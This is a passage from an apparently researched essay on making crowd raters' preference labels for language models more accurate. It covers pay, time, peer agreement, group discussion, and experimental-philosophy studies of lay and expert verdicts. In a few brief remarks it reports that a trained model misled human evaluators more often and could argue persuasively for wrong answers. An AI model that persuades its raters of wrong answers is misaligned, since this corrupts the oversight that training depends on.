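Raters also need knowledge to use tools well. Someone who can't program can see whether code runs but may not know which cases to test, and the programming students in Wen and colleagues' study approved wrong programs after running tests that were too simple. A search for a drug interaction may return pages that disagree. If a language model summarises those pages or criticises an answer, the rater must judge that text too, and may again go by how confident it sounds.

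Nakano and colleagues similarly warned that their model's citations made its answers look more authoritative, and that users might rely on it too much because people tend to trust automated systems. Help from a model should be most useful when it points to something the rater can verify, such as a line of code that fails or a sentence in a source that contradicts the answer.

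## Pay, extra time and discussion

Better instructions and tools give raters new help. A developer can also try to get raters to make better use of what they already know, by paying them more, giving them more time or letting them talk to each other. Higher pay and extra time can bring a rater closer to an expert only if the rater could have reached the expert's verdict with more effort. In a discussion, one rater who sees the problem may be able to correct the others.

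### Higher pay

Mason and Watts (2009) ran two experiments on Mechanical Turk in which workers received a fixed amount for each task and could choose when to stop. Workers on higher rates did more tasks but did them no better. Mason and Watts attribute this to anchoring, because the better-paid workers also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no more motivated than the others. Pay structure mattered more than the amount. Workers with a quota did better work for less money than workers on an equivalent piece rate.

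Later studies found that higher pay sometimes improves quality. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015) attributes the conflicting results to what workers believe they must do to get their work accepted. Higher pay gives them more reason to be careful if they expect the buyer to reject careless work, but not if they expect any answer to be accepted. The paper also found that bonuses for good work raised quality, and that in earlier studies such bonuses usually helped if they were large enough.

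Pay can also change who does the work, as *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) points out in a review of this research. A better-paid project may therefore get better labels because it attracts different people. The review also describes a study by Yin and Chen in which money made little difference to very engaged or very unengaged workers but improved the work of those in between.

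Penalties, like bonuses, can improve performance. In *Crowd IQ*, Van-Gael, Graepel and colleagues (2012) gave Mechanical Turk workers questions from a standard IQ test. Workers did worse when the pay was too low or too high, but better when wrong answers could damage their reputation scores on the site.

These results suggest that pay helps when raters put in too little effort. A crowd rater who reads more carefully may notice that ten cups of coffee a day is bad advice for stress, but could read an answer about a drug interaction five times and still not know whether it was right.

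### Very large bonuses

The bonuses in these studies were small, so perhaps people would avoid these errors if enough money were at stake. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested this with 1,236 students in Nairobi, randomly assigning them a bonus of either 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30) or 13,000 shillings (about $130) for a correct answer. The larger bonus was more than the median student's monthly income.

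The students worked on problems known for producing predictable mistakes:

- In the cognitive reflection test, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10, but it costs 5.
- In the base-rate problems, students estimated, for example, how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have breast cancer. With 1% of women affected, a test that detects 80% of cancers and a false-positive rate of 9.6%, the answer is about 8%. People tend to guess much higher because they overlook how rare the disease is.
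- In the card problems, students chose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule, such as whether everyone drinking alcohol is at least 18.

The base-rate and card problems each came in an abstract version and a more intuitive one. The table shows the results when the bonus was a hundred times larger.

| Problem | Correct with the standard bonus | Extra time spent with the large bonus | Change in correct answers |
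| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cognitive reflection | 38% | 56 seconds | +9.9 points |
| Base rates, abstract | 11% | 142 seconds | −2.7 points |
| Base rates, intuitive | 25% | 191 seconds | +7.5 points |
| Cards, abstract | 19% | 52 seconds | −4.8 points |
| Cards, intuitive | 59% | 29 seconds | +2.8 points |

Only the improvement in cognitive reflection was statistically significant. In a sixth task, students saw an irrelevant number before estimating a quantity, and the large bonus did not reduce the number's influence on their estimates. Enke and colleagues can rule out gains of more than three or four points on the abstract problems, but not gains of 14 to 18 points on the intuitive versions.

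Students may have improved only on the ball problem because its answer is easy to check. A student who doubts that the ball costs 10 can add up the prices, get 120 and see the mistake. A student who overlooks the base rate has no similar check, and one who doesn't know how to combine the three percentages has little to gain from another two minutes. Enke and colleagues likewise conclude that many of these errors come from not knowing how to approach the problem.

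A rater who follows a surface cue could be making either kind of mistake. If they prefer the longer of two answers about a train timetable, they could find the error by checking the timetable, and a bonus might persuade them to do so. If the answers concern contract law, the rater may not know what to check. Although the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study earned more for correct verdicts, the trained model still misled them more often than the untrained one.

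These effects were measured on students solving puzzles, so their sizes may not carry over to crowd raters labeling preferences. But researchers seem too optimistic about how much higher pay improves performance. Enke and colleagues asked 68 experimental economists and Harvard students to predict the results, and the average prediction was that performance would rise by about 25% when the bonus went from standard to large.

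### More time

In the Nairobi study, the large bonus led students to spend 39% longer on each question. On the abstract base-rate problems, they spent more than two extra minutes but did no better. Among students offered the same pay, each additional minute was associated with a gain of only about one percentage point. That correlation could understate the benefit of time, because people who find a problem hard tend to take longer over it.

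The students, however, had up to 100 minutes, and none of them used it all. Wen and colleagues' evaluators did run short of time, and a longer limit would have let them see evidence they had missed. Extra time should therefore help most when the limit stops people from reading or checking, and much less when they have already done what they know how to do. To test this properly, researchers would need to randomly assign raters either three or ten minutes for the same comparisons, at the same hourly wage, and compare both groups' verdicts with those of experts.

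Crowd work usually pays by the task, so raters earn more per hour by working faster. At Hosking and colleagues' rate of £0.60 a pair, a rater who spent three minutes on each would earn £12 an hour, while one who spent ten minutes would earn £3.60. Removing a time limit does little for raters who would lose most of their hourly wage by using the extra time.

### Why paying for accuracy needs an answer key

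Enke and colleagues could pay for accuracy because every problem had a correct answer. A developer can do the same by paying raters for matching gold labels. Many preference labels, though, have no correct answer, and two careful people may choose differently.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, worked out how much this weakens the check. In their model, a rater judges a share η of comparisons carefully and tosses a coin on the rest. If careful raters choose answer A with probability *p*, and the expert chooses it with probability *p<sub>e</sub>*, then the rater matches the expert with probability

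$$\tfrac{1}{2} + 2\eta\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(p_e - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

A rater who tosses a coin every time has η = 0 and matches the expert half the time. The table compares this rater with one who is always careful.

| Careful raters choose A | Expert chooses A | Careful rater matches expert | Coin-tosser matches expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 52% | 50% |
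| 40% | 90% | 42% | 50% |

Expert checks quickly expose careless raters when the preference is clear, but they barely distinguish careless raters from careful ones when it is close. In the last row, most careful crowd raters prefer the answer that the expert rejects, so a bonus for matching the expert would pay the coin-tosser more than a careful rater. Liu, Wang and colleagues think a rater and an expert are unlikely to disagree on most comparisons. Disagreement on a minority would still weaken the check, because a careful rater's losses on those comparisons would partly cancel the gains on the rest.

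They estimated how many labels an expert would have to inspect to tell raters who are nearly always careful from those who are careful less often. For three of four real preference datasets, the estimate was between 100 and 500 labels per rater, even assuming the inspector knows how likely people are to prefer each answer. If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week, a weekly check could require inspecting a few hundred of them. They point out that a developer who could afford this could hire the experts to do the labelling instead.

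Their alternative is to show raters some comparisons twice and pay for consistency. Suppose a careful rater reverses 5% of their own verdicts. Someone careful 95% of the time would repeat about 93 of 100 verdicts, and someone careful 80% of the time would repeat 86. This method needs no expert and doesn't penalise raters for unusual tastes.

Liu, Wang and colleagues then compared two ways of basing pay on either check. One contract pays a fixed bonus to raters who pass a threshold, and the other raises pay in proportion to the score. Both leave the developer worse off than if it could observe the rater's care directly, but the loss shrinks as the number of checks *n* grows, in proportion to 1/*n* under proportional pay and to 1/√(*n* log *n*) with a single bonus. Four times as many checks would cut the loss to about a quarter under proportional pay, but only to a little less than half with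 a single bonus. The researchers also prove that no other contract improves on proportional pay by more than a constant factor.

All of this assumes that raters who save effort choose at random. Raters who always pick the longer answer will pass the consistency check and collect the full bonus without reading either answer.

A similar problem affects labels from the people who use chatbots. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, argue that users know more about their own questions than hired raters do, but have no incentive to compare answers carefully. Companies also can't easily check users' work by adding gold labels or repeated questions to their conversations. Cai and Li propose showing users answers from a stronger and a weaker model, and giving more weight to labels from users who usually prefer the stronger one. Careful users might prefer the stronger model's answer 70% of the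 time, while users who choose at random would prefer it 50% of the time. But if the stronger model's answer is also the longer one in 80% of cases, a user who always picks the longer answer will prefer the stronger model 80% of the time and seem more attentive than a careful user.

### Paying raters to agree

A developer without an answer key can pay raters for agreeing with one another. Suppose two raters judge the same comparisons separately, and each earns 10 cents whenever their verdicts match. The longer answer is better 60% of the time. A rater who checks the answers picks the better one 90% of the time, but checking takes effort that the rater values at 2 cents.

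| What the raters do | Chance of a match | Earnings per comparison, less effort | Correct labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both pick the longer answer | 100% | 10 cents each | 60% |
| Both check | 82% | 6.2 cents each | 90% |
| One checks, one picks the longer answer | 58% | 3.8 cents for the checker, 5.8 for the other | 90% and 60% |

Both raters earn the most when they ignore the content and judge by length. Checking would pay less even if it took no effort, because two people who check sometimes make different mistakes, while two people who measure length always agree. A rater whose partner checks does slightly better by checking too (6.2 cents against 5.8), so two raters who both check have a reason to continue. But a rater who suspects that the other is judging by length can expect to lose money by checking. Raters can settle into judging by length without planning to, since those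 who already favour long answers will keep getting the bonus.

Even so, thinking about other raters can improve accuracy. *Designing incentives for inexpert raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared social and financial incentives for online workers doing content analysis. Most had weak effects, but workers were more accurate when the researchers both asked them to think about how their peers would respond and offered them money. The "surprisingly popular" rule for combining labels similarly uses predictions about other people's answers.

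Madjiheurem, Sintsova and Pu (2016), in *Qualitative Framing of Financial Incentives*, found something similar when workers labelled emotions. They described bonuses in plain English instead of formulas. One description drew on the Peer Truth Serum, a payment rule that rewards matching another worker, especially on an uncommon answer. In preliminary results, this description improved performance on difficult items and made no difference on easy ones.

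These findings are compatible with the two-rater example. If careful readers mostly reach the right answer, expecting to match them gives raters a reason to read carefully. When the task is to label the emotion in a text, what most readers see may be the best available definition of the right answer. Rewarding matches is risky when the easiest way to match is a shared shortcut, such as choosing the longer answer. Paying extra for uncommon labels would not discourage that shortcut, because the longer answer is on the left about half the time, so neither "left" nor "right" is uncommon.

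### Exchanging written arguments

Discussion can correct a shared mistake that voting would preserve. Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016), in *MicroTalk*, asked Mechanical Turk workers whether a sentence showed that a person had lived in a place. One sentence described Ian Khama as the president of Botswana and mentioned his criticism of Robert Mugabe. It didn't state where he had lived, but the labelling rules counted anyone who had held national office as having lived in that country, so the correct answer was yes.

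Workers first answered alone, and some then wrote a justification. When a worker's answer conflicted with an earlier worker's argument, the system showed them that argument and let them change or keep their answer. In an early version, almost as many workers abandoned a right answer because of a bad argument as corrected a wrong answer because of a good one. Showing workers arguments for both sides before their first answer did not help either.

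Drapeau and colleagues therefore looked for workers who reasoned well. Screening workers with questions from a law school admission test gave inconsistent results, but a readability formula worked. They kept only workers whose explanations on practice questions reached a certain reading level. Arguments from these workers raised individual accuracy from 58% to 78%. The full system, which asked for arguments only where they were needed, reached 84%, compared with 58% for majority voting and 64% for a statistical method that estimates each worker's reliability, both at the same cost.

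The majority vote was right 58% of the time, no more often than a single worker, which suggests that the workers shared many of their mistakes. If each had been independently right 58% of the time, a majority of five would have been right about 65% of the time. Argument improved accuracy when voting had not, because a worker who had forgotten the rule about national office could read the counter-argument, check the rule and see that it applied.

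The filter is harder to recommend because reading level depends on the length of words and sentences, which makes it a surface cue, applied to arguments instead of answers. It happened to pick out good reasoners in this experiment, but a worker today could have a language model write a complex explanation for a wrong answer.

### Talking in small groups

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, let workers argue with each other directly. They used the task about where people had lived, which has correct answers, and a more subjective one, deciding whether a text was sarcastic. Each worker first judged ten texts alone. The researchers then formed groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two, and each group discussed its disputed texts in two rounds of online chat.

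After the second round, each worker privately chose one of the original labels or a third option, "irresolvable". Workers also selected reasons for the dispute from a list that included a vague definition, missing context, an overlooked detail, a need for expertise and personal taste.

The design gave workers little reason to agree just for the sake of agreeing. They cast their final votes before seeing anyone else's. Their pay depended on taking part, whereas paying for agreement would have encouraged them to conform. Workers with few disputes got other texts to label, so no one could avoid work by giving popular answers at the start.

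Schaekermann and colleagues found that discussion can improve accuracy. They also found that whether a group settled a dispute depended on how divided it was, why its members disagreed, and how much and how well they discussed the text. Disputes caused by a missed detail are the easiest to settle, since one person can point to the sentence that contains it. If two people use different definitions of sarcasm, they can discover this by talking, but neither can give the other a compelling reason to switch.

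Groups can also agree for poor reasons. Schaekermann and colleagues review earlier research in which jurors who had to be unanimous changed their minds more often and ended up more confident in the verdict. In another study, software that highlighted disagreements led people to align their opinions, sometimes because they genuinely agreed and sometimes to appease one another. Time limits on discussion tended to reduce the number of arguments and polarise the group.

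How much discussion helps depends on who gives way. Suppose a wrong answer looks better than the right one, and each rater has a 30% chance of spotting the error. If three raters vote, the majority will be correct 22% of the time. If they discuss the answers first, and one person who has spotted the error can always convince the other two, the group will be correct whenever at least one of them has spotted it, which is 66% of the time. If a lone dissenter always gives in to the majority, the group will be correct no more often than if it had voted without discussion.

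The last case is worse than voting in one respect, because it hides the disagreement. In the 44% of groups with a lone dissenter, a vote would have recorded a split, which might have prompted the developer to ask an expert. After the discussion, the developer sees three matching labels for the wrong answer. Keeping the original votes alongside the final ones, as Schaekermann and colleagues did in the dataset they released, would preserve the record of that split. In the remaining 34% of groups, no one spotted the error, so no one can point it out in the discussion.

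Live discussion is hard to schedule because people have to be online at the same time. *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd* (2025) proposes using a language model as the discussion partner, asking Socratic questions. That would solve the scheduling problem, but every rater would then have the same partner. If the model favoured one answer, it could bias all the raters in the same direction, and Wen and colleagues' results show that a model can argue persuasively for a wrong answer.

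### Carelessness, missing knowledge and different standards

A developer could use these remedies to find out why crowd raters and experts disagree. The developer would take comparisons on which the two groups chose opposite winners and ask the same crowd raters to judge them again, this time with a remedy. Some raters would change their verdicts even without one, as Dsouza and Kovatchev's students sometimes did, so a randomly chosen control group would repeat the task unchanged.

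A second group would get more time and a bonus for matching gold labels on comparisons with a verifiable answer. If this group's ratings moved towards the experts' more than the control group's did, carelessness or haste caused part of the disagreement. That part is probably the cheapest to remove, although the bonus has to reward something better than consistency or agreement.

A third group would read the expert's reason and be able to check it, for example in a drug database. Raters who changed their minds after checking had lacked knowledge that higher pay alone would not have given them. Raters who changed their minds without checking may have deferred to the expert. Adding a plausible but false argument to some comparisons would show how often raters defer, and the early version of *MicroTalk* suggests that they could do so often.

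Some raters will understand the expert's reason, accept the facts and still prefer the other answer. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study kept their different standards even after discussing practice cases together. A developer can end such a dispute by writing a rule and paying people to follow it, but agreement would rise only because the developer had chosen between two defensible standards.

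## What experimental philosophy found about lay and expert verdicts

Since the early 2000s, experimental philosophers have studied cases where people accept the same facts but give opposite verdicts. They take a story that a philosopher invented to test a theory, give it to people without philosophical training, and compare their answers with philosophers' answers. The story supplies the relevant facts, so a careful lay reader who disagrees with a philosopher isn't missing information. Crowd raters who judge medical or legal answers often lack information that experts have, so it's hard to tell how much of their disagreement with experts has other causes.

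### The stopped clock

Wanda checks the time on a train station clock. The clock stopped days ago but happens to show the correct time. Does Wanda know what time it is?

The example goes back to a version Bertrand Russell published in 1948. Philosophers now call it a Gettier case, after Edmund Gettier, who in 1963 used similar stories against the theory that knowledge is a true belief held for good reasons. Wanda's belief is true, and a station clock is normally a good reason to hold it. But most philosophers say she doesn't know the time, because she is right only by luck, and they conclude that the theory is wrong. Lay people are divided, and many say she does know.

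Philosophers treat such verdicts as evidence for or against a theory, so the lay answers are a problem for them. Other experiments suggest that people's verdicts also vary with their culture, a story's wording and the order in which they read several stories. Some philosophers reply with the reflection defence, which holds that only careful judgments count and that people in surveys answer too quickly. Others use the expertise defence, which holds that trained philosophers notice details that lay people overlook. Developers rely on similar ideas when they expect crowd raters to agree with experts after slowing down, or when they treat an expert's label as correct.

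### Five attempts to make people think harder

Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (2021), in *On Second Thought*, tested the reflection defence in five studies with just over 1,800 people from Mechanical Turk. If the defence is right, they reasoned, lay people who reflect should give different answers from those who don't, and their answers should be closer to the philosophers'. A control group simply read a story and answered a question about it. Other groups did the same with one of four additions:

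- They had to wait 40 to 60 seconds before answering, with instructions to read slowly and imagine variations on the story.
- They expected double pay if they gave the "right" answer. Everyone in this group received the money, whatever they said.
- They knew in advance that they would have to explain their answer in detail.
- They first solved a short mathematical puzzle, a common way of putting people in an analytical frame of mind.

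The table gives a p-value for each study, which is the probability of seeing differences at least as large as those observed if the treatments had no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

| Study | Story | People | p-value for the treatments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Stopped clock | 179 | 0.36 |
| 2 | Stopped clock, with extra pay and explanations only | 264 | 0.017 |
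| 3 | History exam | 385 | 0.86 |
| 4 | Film studio | 701 | 0.85 |
| 5 | Stolen theorem | 274 | 0.28 |

In the first study, people who expected extra pay or had to explain themselves seemed slightly more likely to agree with philosophers, so Kneer and colleagues repeated those two treatments with larger groups. This time, both groups were less likely than the control group to agree with philosophers and more likely to say that Wanda knows the time. The difference was significant for people who expected extra pay (p = 0.004), but it could easily be chance for those who had to explain themselves (p = 0.15).

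The effect of pay could also be due to chance. Kneer and colleagues compared a treatment with a control group 18 times across the five studies. If no treatment had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be about a 7% chance of at least one p-value of 0.004 or less. Kneer and colleagues offer no firm explanation for the change between the two studies beyond random variation in who took part.

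The third study was about Kate, who has prepared for a history exam but goes blank when a question asks when Queen Elizabeth died. She eventually writes 1603, without much conviction, and is right. Most philosophers think that nobody can know something without believing it. In the control condition, however, more than 80% of the people who judged whether Kate knew the date said yes, compared with 30% of those who judged whether she believed it. None of the treatments made a significant difference.

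In the fourth study, a film studio's chief executive hears that a new policy will increase profits and make the films artistically better or, in another version, worse. He doesn't care about the art, adopts the policy, and the prediction comes true. Few philosophers, if any, think his knowledge of the outcome depends on whether it was good. Participants were much more willing to say he knew the films would get worse than to say he knew they would get better, and again no treatment had a significant effect.

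The evidence from these two studies is weaker than it looks from the high p-values. To bring lay people closer to the philosophers, a treatment would have to narrow the gap between "knew" and "believed", or between better films and worse ones. The p-values in the table seem to come from comparing overall answers across the treatments, and a treatment could narrow a gap by raising the lower answers and lowering the higher ones, which could leave the overall average unchanged.

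The fifth study used a story by the philosopher Saul Kripke. In the story, John has learned at school that a man called Gödel proved a famous theorem, but a man called Schmidt actually proved it and Gödel took the credit. Nearly all philosophers say that when John uses the name "Gödel", he is talking about the man who took the credit, while many Americans say he is talking about the man who proved the theorem. All four treatments slightly reduced agreement with philosophers, but not significantly.

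Kneer and colleagues also looked for people who reflected without prompting. Slower participants gave much the same answers as faster ones, and scores on a questionnaire about how much people enjoy analytical thinking did not predict their answers either.

### What the five studies could have missed

Small effects could have gone unnoticed. The first study had only about 36 people in each group. If one treatment had raised agreement with philosophers from 40% to 60%, a direct comparison with the control group would have missed the change about six times out of ten. The later studies had more people per treatment, and Kneer and colleagues argue that small effects wouldn't be enough to support the defence. A treatment that moved answers about Kate by five or ten points would leave most of a 50-point gap.

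The treatments were also mild. Base pay was 20 or 30 cents in the first four studies and 50 cents in the last, so nobody could gain more than 50 cents by thinking harder. Participants who were made to wait 40 seconds may not have spent all of that time thinking. Much larger bonuses barely helped the students in Nairobi on problems they didn't know how to approach, but those problems had correct answers, whereas people promised money for the "right" answer about Wanda may have wondered what the researchers wanted to hear.

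The researchers discarded 626 sets of answers, about a quarter of the total, mostly because people had failed an attention or comprehension check. The exclusions were sensible, since someone who misread the story can't give a useful verdict on it, but they also removed the careless readers whom a bonus or a delay might have helped most. The results therefore apply only to people who had read the story properly.

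Kneer and colleagues suggest that reflection changes an answer when people can see that they made a mistake by their own standards. People can do this with the bat-and-ball problem by checking the arithmetic, but someone who says that Wanda knows the time has no similar check, so further thought mostly produces reasons for the answer they already gave. The five studies fit this explanation but did not test it directly, because none of their stories had an answer that people could check in this way.

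If the explanation is right, the studies have little bearing on a crowd rater who overlooked a dangerous drug interaction, because that rater would recognise the mistake after seeing the evidence. They are more relevant to labels about tone or whether a chatbot should have refused a request. Requiring raters to justify these labels in writing may give the developer better arguments for the same verdicts.

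### Thinking alone and thinking together

Everyone in these studies reflected alone. Antti Kauppinen, a defender of philosophers' methods, argued in 2007 that this kind of survey can't reveal what people would think after proper reflection. To find that out, he thought, a philosopher has to talk with people, vary the example, draw out what their answers imply and clear up misunderstandings.

Kneer and colleagues accept that they did not test reflection of this kind, but reply that philosophers don't usually reach their own verdicts that way. Gettier's readers decided whether his characters had knowledge as soon as they read the stories, and compared the stories afterwards. Kneer and colleagues also object to definitions of reflection that exclude survey answers from the start, because experiments should test whether careful thought removes a bias. These are good replies to the claim that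 philosophers' verdicts are more reflective than lay people's, but they don't show what would happen if lay people discussed the clock with someone who disagreed.

Ambardekar (2024), in *On The Epistemic Value of Reflection*, makes a similar point against the philosopher Hilary Kornblith, who has used psychological evidence to argue that reflection is unreliable. People often sincerely give reasons that had little to do with their choice. In one experiment, shoppers preferred the stockings on the right of a display and explained their choice by the knit or the workmanship. Ambardekar argues that even if such evidence counts against reflecting alone, it doesn't automatically count against people questioning each other's reasons. Ambardekar does not claim to show that reflection is reliable overall.

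Workers on *MicroTalk* did correct one another's mistakes by exchanging arguments, but they could appeal to a labelling rule, and no such rule covers Wanda's case. A direct test would pair people who disagree about the clock, with no philosopher present, and count how many change their minds in each direction. If far more people moved towards the philosophers' answer than away from it, that would support Kauppinen. If similar numbers moved each way, that would suggest that discussion favours the more persuasive speaker, whichever answer they defend.

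### Telling the story in stages

Earlier studies had presented each Gettier case all at once, without clearly separating the source of the bad luck from the source of the good luck. Turri (2013), in *A conspicuous art*, suspected that lay people needed more guidance to notice both, so he divided each story into three screens. The character forms a sensible belief on the first screen, bad luck threatens to make it false on the second, and unrelated good luck makes it true after all on the third. After each screen, participants had to say whether the belief was true.

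In one story, Robert puts a rare silver dollar on display in his library, leaves the room and tells his guests that there is such a coin in the library. By then a thief has stolen it, but another coin of the same kind has been hidden in the fireplace for 200 years. 11% of participants said that Robert "really knows" there is such a coin in the library. In a version where Robert's coin had only fallen onto the rug, 84% said that he knew.

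Turri also adapted a story that Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman had used in 2012. Katie leaves a pen on her coffee table and takes a shower. While she showers, one burglar steals the pen and another absent-mindedly leaves an identical one on the table. Starmans and Friedman found that 69% of people thought Katie really knew there was a pen on the table, and Turri found 57% when he repeated the study. The figure fell to 44% when he told the story in stages and separated the burglars' actions more clearly, and to 24% when Katie's husband, rather than a burglar, left the second pen.

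These comparisons change the plot as well as the presentation. A better test kept the plot the same. In the story, Grace leaves a blue pen on her coffee table, and while she showers, passing construction traffic shakes the room. The pen falls to the floor, and another blue pen, hidden for years in the light fitting, drops onto the table. Five groups of about 30 people read different versions of this story.

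| What happens while Grace is in the shower | "Really knows" there is a pen on the table |
| --- | --- |
| Her pen stays on the table | 81% |
| Her pen stays and the hidden pen joins it | 76% |
| Her pen falls off and nothing replaces it | 16% |
| The hidden pen replaces hers, told on one screen | 48% |
| The hidden pen replaces hers, told in three stages | 29% |

Telling the story in stages lowered the share by 19 points, but the groups were so small that the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). It was significant only when Turri weighted each answer by the participant's confidence and tested for a change in the direction he had predicted. The large effects in his other stories were therefore probably partly due to their plots.

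The questions between screens may also have influenced participants' answers. Before learning about the second pen, participants had to say that there was no pen on the table, which committed them to the view that Grace was wrong. Turri points out that participants in the version with the coin on the rug also answered repeated questions and still said that Robert knew. But in that version the correct answer was "yes" every time, so nobody had to say that Robert was wrong. Repeating the experiment with all three screens but without the middle question would show how much that question matters.

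Screening also affected one of Turri's results. In 2001, 61% of 23 American students with family origins in India, Pakistan or Bangladesh said that the character in a Gettier case really knew. Turri gave people in India a story told in stages and reports that only 15% said this, which he presents as a reason to doubt that the verdict depends on culture. That figure leaves out 54 of the 81 participants, who failed a comprehension question, and rises to 33% when they are included. The survey was in English, which was not the first language of most of those who passed, so some of those who failed may have struggled with the text. The result still differs from the one in 2001, but the two studies used different stories.

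Labelling instructions can work like Turri's screens. Under the manual for *WebGPT*, raters had to mark unsupported claims before choosing an answer, which drew their attention to missing support they might have ignored. A developer can check whether this step helped, because a claim either has a source or doesn't. If raters instead have to consider warmth before accuracy, their labels may become more alike without becoming more correct.

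### Better judges or products of a school

Training in philosophy might help people see what knowledge is, or it might teach them to use the word as other philosophers do. Starmans and Friedman (2020) tried to distinguish these possibilities in *Expert or Esoteric?* by comparing 204 philosophers and 336 lay people with 1,581 academics from seven other disciplines, who also pursue knowledge for a living. If careful intellectual work were enough to produce the philosophers' verdict, the other academics would share it.

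Like lay people, academics outside philosophy attributed knowledge in some Gettier cases where philosophers denied it. They were more sceptical overall than either lay people or philosophers, so a general readiness to attribute knowledge doesn't explain their verdicts.

A reminder that the character could be wrong made lay people and academics outside philosophy much less willing to say the character had knowledge, but it did not affect the philosophers. Such a reminder therefore changes the size of the gap between experts and everyone else.

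Ho (2020), in *Not Esoteric, Just Fallible*, defends the philosophers. When a character's belief was false, no philosopher in Starmans and Friedman's study said the character had knowledge, but 52% of lay people and 29% of the other academics did. Ho argues that almost everyone accepts on reflection that nobody can know something false, so the philosophers were right and many others were confused or careless. Ho adds that people who get this easier question wrong are poor judges of Gettier cases.

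The argument is weaker if lay people were speaking loosely, because someone who uses a word loosely in a survey may still be able to judge a harder case. Starmans and Friedman suggest that people who call a false belief "knowledge" don't mean it literally, and will often choose "only thinks she knows" if offered it. In Turri's study, which offered a similar option, 16% said that Grace knew there was a pen when there wasn't one.

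Ho also concedes that philosophers may be wrong about some Gettier cases. Lay people usually attribute knowledge when the character's original evidence was sound, as when Katie really did put a pen on the table, and usually deny it when the evidence was misleading. In one of Turri's stories, a man sees a mule painted to look like a zebra while a real zebra is hidden on the same floor, and none of the 24 participants said he knew there was a zebra there. A growing number of philosophers accept the lay verdict on cases with sound evidence.

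The stopped-clock case doesn't fit this division well, because its evidence is misleading and lay people are still split. In *Gettier Cases*, Blouw, Buckwalter and Turri argue that the term "Gettier case" covers such different stories that philosophers should replace it with more precise terms. So a gap between lay and expert verdicts on the stopped clock may not hold for other Gettier cases.

Philosophers also disagree with the textbook view of some cases. In another case, a driver looks at a real barn without realising that most of the "barns" nearby are painted fronts. The textbook view is that he doesn't know he is looking at a barn, but when researchers ask specialists in the theory of knowledge about similar stories, the specialists tend to say that the person does know. An individual expert's verdict can therefore differ from the consensus that a developer might use as a gold label.

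Ho proposes giving academics from other fields philosophical training to test whether philosophers are right or merely trained to agree. If these critical and highly educated people came to accept the philosophers' verdicts, Ho would take that as a sign that the verdicts are plausible. But they might accept the verdicts only because the training taught them a convention. Ho also suggests pairing each case with an argument that the person in it has or lacks knowledge, which would be more informative. If only one side's arguments persuade people, that side probably has the better case, but if people accept whichever argument they read, their agreement is little evidence for either side.

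Even this experiment would not account for selection. A student who is sure that Wanda knows the time may find philosophy unconvincing and choose another subject, so some of the agreement among philosophers could come from who stays. Scholman and colleagues had the same problem with crowd workers, because they never trained people who had failed the selection test.

No measurement or reference book can show whether Wanda knows the time, so developers can't justify giving a philosopher's label extra weight in the way they can for a pharmacist's label on a drug interaction. They would first have to decide whether the label should record how most people use a word or how specialists do.

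### Order effects in experts

The expertise defence holds that philosophers' judgments are better than lay people's. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) argue in *Moral Intuitions* that this defence requires philosophers' verdicts to differ from lay people's and to depend less on factors that everyone agrees are irrelevant. Researchers can test this without knowing which verdict is correct.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether the order in which people read moral dilemmas, such as the trolley problem, affects their judgments. In one version, a person can save five people from a runaway vehicle by switching it onto a track where it will kill one. In another, the only way to save the five is to push someone into its path. People who read about pushing first were more likely to judge the two acts morally equivalent than people who read about the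 switch first. The effect was about as large for professional philosophers as for the comparison groups.

The order of the cases also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. One was the doctrine of double effect, which treats killing someone as a means of saving others as worse than causing a death as a side effect. A philosopher might therefore give a principle that fits both verdicts, even though the order had helped produce the principle as well as the verdicts. Similarly, when a developer asks experts to explain their labels, a consistent explanation is weak evidence that the stated principle came before the labels.

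Three years later, Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, gave the experts a better chance to avoid bias. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They made half of each group wait 15 seconds before answering and told them to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. The cases were close to famous examples, so that specialists could recognise them and anticipate what was coming.

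Some questions tested the effect of wording. In one, a disease threatens 800 people. One version offers participants a choice between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. The other describes the same options as 600 certain deaths and a three-in-four chance that all 800 die. People tend to choose the certain option when the options are described as lives saved, and the gamble when they are described as deaths.

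Philosophers were as susceptible as the other academics to both order and wording. The delay did not reduce either effect, and neither did familiarity with the problems, a stable prior opinion or expertise on the exact issue. Participants reported their own familiarity, stability of opinion and expertise, so some may have overrated their knowledge. In the comparison group, 87% had doctorates, so the study shows that philosophical training added no protection beyond other advanced training. It does not show how either group would compare with crowd raters.

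*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on Daily Nous, reports that later studies have confirmed the order effects. *Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases*, on the same site, reports that when a word has a familiar sense and a less common one, readers may carry over assumptions from the familiar sense even where they don't apply. Philosophers were no less prone to this mistake than lay people, despite their greater skill with concepts.

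Philosophers' training does seem to help on some other tasks. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite research in which philosophers did better than others on the cognitive reflection test, which includes the bat-and-ball problem. They also cite a study in which the wording of the disease problem influenced intelligence analysts more than college students. So experience in a field doesn't protect against every bias that might affect judgments in it. *Philosophical expertise under the microscope* (2020) argues that researchers should test philosophers' expertise one kind of judgment at a time instead of accepting or rejecting it as a whole.

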